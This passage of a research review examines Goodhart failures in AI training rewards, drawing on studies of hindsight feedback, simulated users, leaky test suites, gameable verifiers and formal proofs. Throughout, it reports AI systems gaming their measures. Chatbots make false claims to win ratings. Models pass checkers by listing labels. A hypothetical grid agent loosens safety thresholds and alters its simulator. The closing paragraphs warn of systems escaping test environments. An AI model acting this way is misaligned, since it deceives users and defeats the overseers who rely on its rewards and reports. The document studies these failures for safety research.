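The experiment mainly tests causal Goodhart, though Liang and colleagues don't use the four-way division. When a chatbot is honest, a customer who believes a product is suitable is usually right, so belief links the product's quality to the rating. A false claim is an intervention that raises the belief and the rating without improving the product, and other proxies that can be raised without raising the goal fail in the same way. The false claim also lowers true utility, because the customer acts on the false belief.

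The failure could be called adversarial if the chatbot aims to influence what the customer believes. That label seems more plausible here than for models that found trigger words by chance, because the chatbot is given the correct table. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) used the same shopping task and controlled whether the chatbot's table showed the required feature as present, absent or unspecified. It found that RLHF can make assistants more prone to claims that disregard the truth. But training could produce this behaviour by reinforcing claims that earn high ratings. Neither experiment varied whether the assistant had information about how users would rate it, or whether it had anything to gain from a high rating.

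The shopping experiment switches grounding on and off but never removes the mechanism, which is the chatbot's influence on what users believe about the products. Showing users the full table would remove most of that influence, so immediate and hindsight feedback should then train equally good assistants. If hindsight feedback still did better, part of its benefit would have to come from something else.

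One possible explanation for the difference is that the labels were more accurate. The arms received the same number of comparisons, but an evaluator who knows the outcome judges more accurately, even if nobody has tried to mislead them. The study had no arm that matched the two kinds of feedback for accuracy.

The researchers didn't vary random error in the ratings or build in a relationship that stops holding at extreme values. The experiment therefore can't show whether hindsight helps with regressional or extremal failures.

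### Can a simulated outcome replace a real one?

Outcome grounding normally requires observed outcomes, but Liang and colleagues argue that simulated ones can be enough, even if the simulator is inaccurate. The simulator isn't given what the assistant told the user, so its errors don't depend on the assistant's words and the assistant has no incentive to distort what it says. In one test, they replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the assistant's own, much smaller model. With PPO, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback.

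Their theorem doesn't establish this claim. It concerns an evaluator who sees the first N steps of an outcome and discounts each successive step by a factor γ. The value of the unseen steps shrinks in proportion to γ^(N+1). If γ is 0.9 and the reward at each step can vary by 1 unit, the unseen steps can change a comparison by at most about 1.1 units after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. This is a reason to wait longer before asking. But the theorem treats ordinary RLHF as the case where N is 0, and it has no term for beliefs that the assistant has inflated or for a simulator's errors.

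The argument does hold for random errors. If the simulator is wrong 20% of the time regardless of what the customer buys, training still favours the suitable television, just as training with randomly flipped verdicts still favoured right answers.

Systematic errors are different, because the assistant can exploit them even when the simulator doesn't read the conversation. Suppose no television on offer is suitable, but the simulator wrongly approves one brand 70% of the time. Selling that brand earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while an honest answer earns 0. The assistant can't change the simulator's errors, but it can steer customers towards the products that the simulator overrates.

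The simulator had little opportunity to make such errors in the shopping task, because the table usually shows whether an item has a feature. There is no such table for predicting how a career change or a medical decision will turn out. The test with the smaller simulator is encouraging, but Liang and colleagues didn't plant a systematic error to see whether the assistant would find it.

The assistant can also influence the feedback more directly. The evaluator still sees the conversation alongside the outcome, so a charming excuse could earn a bad outcome a better rating. A simulator predicting weeks of a user's behaviour also needs the conversation in its prompt, because what the assistant said affects what the user does, so its predictions depend on the assistant's words too.

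One solution is to have a model read the conversation and predict the user's action, then have a second model predict the consequences from that action alone. This suits shopping, where the action is a purchase. It would be harder for advice about a quarrel, where the consequences depend on what the user says and how they say it.

Simulated people can also respond unrealistically. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested language models that played students with a particular misconception. Feedback about that misconception changed their behaviour barely more than feedback about a different one. They tended to drop the misconception and solve the problem again. If a simulated user recovered from bad advice this easily, the advice would seem less harmful than it is.

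Liang and colleagues compared their simulated user with people. In ten scenarios with 30 participants each, the model's choice of shop matched the majority's every time, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. However, the scenarios came from the training set, and the agreement might not hold for an assistant trained on that model's feedback.

An outcome report can be accurate but incomplete. In one failure the researchers report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it and the racks were adjustable, so the outcome report didn't reveal the problem. By the paper's formula, the purchase was worth 0.81 instead of 1.

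### What users can see, and when

No published study appears to have repeated the training comparison with outcomes that real users lived through. Later studies test parts of the idea.

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained small language models every night on attempts that a judge had accepted during the day. In the version closest to hindsight feedback, the judge was a separate, frozen model, so the learner could not change it. The judge read the simulated user's request and reaction but not what the learner had done.

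On a shopping benchmark, users knew the result of each purchase. For two weeks, the best version of this judge kept four of five learners close to those trained on true outcomes. Their performance then declined, and by day 60 they were no better than models that judged their own work, apparently because correct lessons were too scarce. On a customer-service benchmark, users saw only the conversation. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the lessons it accepted were failures that the customer had thanked the assistant for. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled test of whether seeing the outcome matters. But it shows that protecting the judge from the learner isn't enough if the judge has no information about the outcome.

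Users can also rate too early, after seeing only the first effects of an action. In another task from Williams and colleagues, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rated the assistant after acting. The simulated first experience was pleasant, so the assistant learned to play down the risks and encourage users to go ahead. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, but the timing problem is general. If a habit brings 3 units of pleasure in the first week and takes away 1 unit in every later week, the user is ahead until week four, and ratings collected before then would reward the assistant for recommending the habit.

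Late ratings can correct only the mistakes that users have discovered, so some harms may never show up in them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied user ratings of more than 500,000 interactions with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when users had adopted false beliefs, apparently without noticing. It was well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that the chatbot had drafted and then regretting it. The researchers identified these actions partly by users' expressions of regret, so some of the drop in ratings results from how they selected the cases.

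In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, a small study that is the nearest field test of asking evaluators twice, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight people a browser extension that asked them to rate conversations with chatbots. It asked again when their browsing or email suggested that they had acted on the advice, and collected 71 follow-ups over two weeks. Ratings of trust changed, mostly downwards (p = 0.045), and participants said that checking the results had changed their minds. Because participants rated six qualities, one result at that level is weak evidence. The researchers also didn't train a model on the ratings.

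Some developers already train on immediate reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give an answer a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions among live users. Love reactions also correlated with long-term use of the product, but the researchers caution that the reward alone would mainly capture positive tone.

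Waiting for a real outcome is feasible, but the outcome may be weak evidence about any one conversation. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about either a personal problem or their hobbies. About 95% returned two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no better than that of the hobby group. If the effect of advice is too small to detect among 2,302 people, one person's later well-being would be a very noisy reward for one conversation. Whether people followed the advice is easier to measure, but rewarding that would have favoured advice that brought them no lasting benefit.

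## When the measured outcome is itself a proxy

A designer who replaces ratings with outcomes still has to choose which outcome to record, and when. But in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) argue that outcomes are a different kind of reward from human labels, language-model judges and reward models. They argue that these are all models of correctness, and that a strong enough optimiser will eventually exploit any fixed model. They write, "Reality is the unique reward function that cannot be gamed, only predicted." They propose that an AI system state its reasoning as claims with probabilities attached. A learned model would score the claims immediately, and observed outcomes would later correct that model.

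### Selecting by execution

In the simplest experiment, the aim was to find a hidden program made of four arithmetic steps, such as adding 1 or squaring. A candidate program's true value was the share of eight inputs on which its output matched the hidden program's. One selector ran every candidate on the eight inputs. The other was trained on 1,000 scored examples to predict that share from the candidate's steps.

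A single random candidate scored 0.08 on average. Selecting among 2,048 candidates by execution raised this to 0.83. With selection by the learned predictor, the score peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, while the predicted score kept rising.

The fall did not recur in a larger version with preregistered hypotheses and pass criteria. A similar predictor levelled off at about 0.18, and a stronger one was still improving at 4,096 candidates, where it achieved 59% of what execution did.

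They also trained a small Qwen model on Python problems with four rewards. Three came from copies of the same simple reward model. One copy stayed fixed, and the other two were refitted every 25 steps on a tenth of the latest answers, one using labels from a language-model judge and the other using labels from running the code. The fourth reward came from running every answer.

| Source of the reward | Final training reward | Final reward from running the code |
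|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 0.615 | 0.063 |
| Refitted on a judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Refitted on executed outcomes | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| Execution | 0.460 | 0.460 |

Outcomes beat the same number of judge's labels, but those labels were off by 0.32 on average, so the advantage may come from accuracy alone. These are single runs, and even the execution arm finished well below its own best stretch of 0.687, so something other than the reward model's flaws may have lowered the final scores. Outcomes also gave poor warning of the proxy-goal gap, since the reward model's measured error on the executed answers had almost no rank correlation (0.06) with the gap at the time.

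These experiments give good evidence that measured outcomes can improve on a shallow prediction, but they can't test whether those outcomes can be gamed. Both defined the true goal as the result of running the code, so the gap in the execution arm is zero by definition. A program that matched all eight inputs but failed on a ninth would have counted as perfect.

### A deployed test suite that accepts wrong programs

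Zhang's preregistered comparison of a few original tests with many extra ones shows the effect of ordinary flaws in the outcome measure. After 400 training steps, both arms of the main Qwen model attempted 292 new problems, and Zhang scored their answers with extra tests.

The arm with the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On the new problems it scored only 0.20 points lower, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. Zhang had decided in advance that a loss of less than 1.5 points was acceptable. That margin is generous, because training raised scores on new problems by only 1.6 to 2.9 points. The interval still makes it unlikely that the weaker original tests deprived the model of most of its improvement.

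Much of the extra reward was probably there from the start. The original tests accepted wrong programs even from the untrained model, and the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed at about 15% throughout training. The training score was too high at every step, but the proxy-goal gap can't have grown much, because it counts only the rise during training.

This is very different from the planted "python" trigger, which destroyed a model's ability to do arithmetic. One reason is that the natural flaws were specific to particular problems. On the 77 problems that Zhang's audit had flagged before training, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. A wrong program that passes the tests for one problem earns no reward on the next, whereas "python" earned a reward on every sum.

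Right programs also earned the same reward as wrong ones that passed. Suppose that in a group of eight programs, three are right, one is wrong but passes, and four fail. All four passing programs get an advantage of 1, so the reward does not favor the wrong one over the right ones.

Training favoured wrong code when only wrong code passed the original tests. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed those tests failed the extra ones. But the wrong programs shared no single trick that training could reinforce. For the most common persistent error, the audit confirmed 55 programs as wrong, all of them different.

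Zhang then ran 800 steps with a DeepSeek and a Llama model and found no growth in the share of groups in which only false positives passed. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong, but the Llama result is weaker because the experiment would have missed a rise of four percentage points about 63% of the time. All the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs, so a larger model might still find a trick that works across problems.

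Training on the original tests may also have done some harm that the average doesn't show. On new problems whose original tests were leaky, the Qwen model trained on original tests did 1.6 points worse than its counterpart. But the DeepSeek model did 1.4 points better, and Zhang treats both results as exploratory.

The extra tests are also a proxy. Some of them reject correct code, and 1.4% of the programs rewarded under them failed the original tests. Zhang could therefore measure the effect of replacing a weak outcome measure with a stronger one, but not with the true goal.

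### A checker that tests labels instead of rules

A single trick that works on every problem is much more dangerous. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a rule that explained the difference. A good answer might be "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker tested only whether the answer labeled each train correctly, so a model could also pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

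Two copies of Olmo-3-7B differed only in the checker used to train them. The second checker renamed the trains and cars before testing the answer, so a real rule still worked but a list of the old names didn't. With the original checker, the two scores separated after about 250 steps, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero.

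This experiment is close to a clean test of causal Goodhart, though Helff and colleagues don't use that term. When a model tries to find the rule, correct labels are evidence that it found the correct one. But a model can also produce the correct labels by listing the trains, without finding the rule. The experiment turns this shortcut on or off while keeping the task and the model the same.

They also looked for the shortcut in finished models. GPT-5 nano used it on 184 of the 250 hardest problems. GPT-5 mini never used it at low reasoning effort, but used it on 32 of 1,000 problems at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort. Models not trained with verifiable rewards never used it, although the researchers had to infer how OpenAI's models were trained.

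Renaming blocks only this way of passing with a wrong rule. If every eastbound train in a problem happens to have three cars, the rule "three cars" passes both checkers even when the intended rule is about colour. Catching that error would require testing the rule on new trains.

A more general fix is to check some answers by hand. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives a correction to training that uses the correctness labels from these audits. The correction reduced reward hacking and increased correctness in simple simulated decision problems. It requires an auditor who can recognise a correct answer even when the outcome measure misjudges it.

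### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Formal proof is the best candidate for a reward that can't be gamed. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, a small program called the kernel verifies every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to translate the original problem into that statement.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of Lean problems. Its automated checks produced 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of the collections, including 398 with mechanical proof of a defect. Many of the other warnings may be harmless, and the same problem can appear in several versions.

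Some defects come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Lean also defines 2 divided by 0 as 0. A statement can therefore look right to a mathematician but mean something else. In one problem about the shortest period of a sequence, the translation required that no smaller number be a period. Zero counts as a period of every sequence, so the assumptions contradicted each other and a model could prove anything from them.

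Such errors can make a score too low as well as too high. The researchers corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved 3 of the corrected versions and the other solved 2. The opposite happened when an AI system called Aristotle proved a version of Erdős Problem 124 that was weaker than the one Erdős intended. Nobody noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof.

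The audit documents flaws in the statements, but it does not train a model against them, so it can't show how often training would exploit them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that offers some reassurance. It translated a model's majority answers into Lean and rewarded them only if a proof succeeded. About 15% of the answers that passed were wrong, yet one model trained this way scored almost as well on average as when it was trained on the true answers (35.40 versus 35.56).

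Correct proofs can also be a poor measure of progress. In *ProofVMM* (2026), one contribution to a larger proof project contained 21 verified auxiliary theorems, but none was on the path to the project's main target, which remained open. A reward for each verified theorem would have counted all 21 as progress.

### Scores compared with a withheld physical reference

In a physical experiment, researchers can measure what the score leaves out by withholding a more complete reference from the optimiser. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *OPERA*, using simulations of three optical tasks: shaping a beam of light, measuring a surface in three dimensions, and reconstructing the phase of light waves. Language models chose each operation and received a score calculated from the observations, while the researchers compared the result with the true surface, phase map or target pattern.

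The researchers also gave some models "residuals", separate measurements of how far the experiment departed from each required physical condition. To vary the optimisation pressure, they told some models to prioritise raising the score immediately. The table shows the share of decisions that raised the score without improving the physical result.

| Instruction | Score only | Score and residuals |
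|---|---|---|
| Choose the next valid operation | 23.6% | 0.9% |
| Prioritise raising the score | 39.0% | 1.9% |

The extra pressure raised the failure rate by 15.4 points when the models saw only the score, and by 1.0 point when they also saw the residuals. When shaping a beam, a model could earn a higher score while sending light to the wrong places, because the score did not fully count stray light. When measuring a surface, it could appear to cover more area without obtaining additional valid depth readings.

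Part of the benefit came from keeping the measurements separate, because a single number shows that something is wrong but not what to fix. In another comparison, the failure rate was 39.5% with the score alone, 11.6% when the researchers combined the residuals into one number, and 2.3% when they listed each residual separately.

The residuals did not include the true result, so partial measurements of the right conditions can largely substitute for it. However, nobody trained the models to score well on the residuals, and an optimiser trained to do so might also find conditions that the residuals omit. The experiment doesn't assign the failures to any of the four mechanisms.

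The timing of the measurement also mattered. In a harder version of the phase task, 12 of the 40 runs that reached the target with residual feedback later fell below it. A designer who recorded only whether a run ever reached the target would have counted all 40 as successes.

Researchers can also use known outcomes to rewrite a judge's grading instructions. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) did this with records of AI agents' attempts at tasks. The judge then assessed new records without seeing the outcomes. On customer-service tasks, it passed 11.5% of failed attempts, compared with 17.3% for a judge with generic instructions.

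That difference comes from only three attempts. The same three attempts account for the difference in the judges' overall agreement with the outcomes, which the paper reports is not significant (p = 0.248), so the lower false-pass rate is equally uncertain. On shopping tasks, the judge with the new instructions ranked results slightly better, but the generic judge's scores were closer to the true ones. Nobody optimised an agent against either judge. The customer-service outcome is itself incomplete because it depends on the final state of a database, so a rude agent that made the right change would count as a success.

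### How much an outcome measure would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue against relying on any fixed outcome measure. They call an objective consequentialist if it depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieved them. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid and earns a reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Outages really do fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

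A designer could forbid this once someone had thought of it. Their theorem concerns how much a designer would have to specify to rule out all such failures. It sets a minimum for the information, in bits, that the proxy M must carry about the true goal G if a highly capable agent is to stay above a safety threshold v:

information ≥ (1/p) · D(v ‖ u)

Here p is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The number u is roughly the true value that results from maximising an unrelated objective. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and u. The threshold lies between u and the value of acting without any knowledge, and they expect such action to be useless but mostly harmless.

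Suppose v is 0.5 and u is 0.01, so D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which a large dataset could hold. But Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive. They think specifying even one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that a designer would need to specify millions or billions of safe outcomes in case the first ones proved unattainable.

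The basic theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. In reality, someone who learns that one blackout is bad can infer that a similar one is bad too, so the size of the bound depends on how well the designer's information generalises as well as on how rare safe outcomes are.

They extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes with the same value, and argue that the requirement can stay just as large. This assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If each outcome instead had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, a group of a million would have a 63% chance of containing at least one attainable outcome, and the factor 1/p would fall from a million to about 1.6. The actual factor is presumably somewhere in between.

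The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment and fully maximises a fixed proxy. The paper proves that weaker optimisation can produce a better result than no optimisation, even when the proxy contains very little information about the goal. It does not give a method for finding the right amount of optimisation. It suggests learning people's preferences continually instead of fixing the objective in advance.

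### The four mechanisms in an outcome measure

Regressional Goodhart also occurs when wrong programs pass their tests by luck, and one reason they can is that the tests are a small random sample. Suppose 1% of programs are correct and each of the others fails on half of all inputs. With three random tests per program, only 7% of the programs that pass are correct, compared with 91% with ten tests. If every program is run on the same three tests, the same wrong programs pass every time, and training can reinforce them.

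An outcome measure can be vulnerable to the extremal Goodhart effect if it is reliable only over the range or period in which the designer checked it. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics checker that accepts off-by-one answers when the correct answer is 10,000 or more. On the energy grid, slightly looser thresholds might prevent needless shutdowns, so a lower outage count would mean better service, but much looser thresholds would also keep lowering the count until they led to a blackout.

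The causal form requires a way to change the recorded outcome without achieving what it was supposed to indicate, as when a model lists the trains. Even accurate prediction can be gamed this way. A system rewarded for forecasting a shop's sales could predict zero and then cause the shop to close. Reddy M and Karmakar acknowledge that a system could learn to make the world more predictable in undesirable ways, and conclude that the reward must come from predictions about a world the agent doesn't manipulate. This is a much narrower claim than that reality can't be gamed.

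In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with its own goal would look for weaknesses in how the designer collects outcomes. Reddy M and Karmakar tested part of this with a search program that detected each refit of the reward model and moved to kinds of program for which the model had no execution results yet. The model's average overestimate was 0.26 without refitting and 0.04 with it. But the search program could not interfere with the execution itself. None of the misleading programs they found attacked the testing software, but they don't expect that to remain true of more capable systems, which they warn might break out of the test environment, delay the measurement, or make only claims that are easy to confirm.
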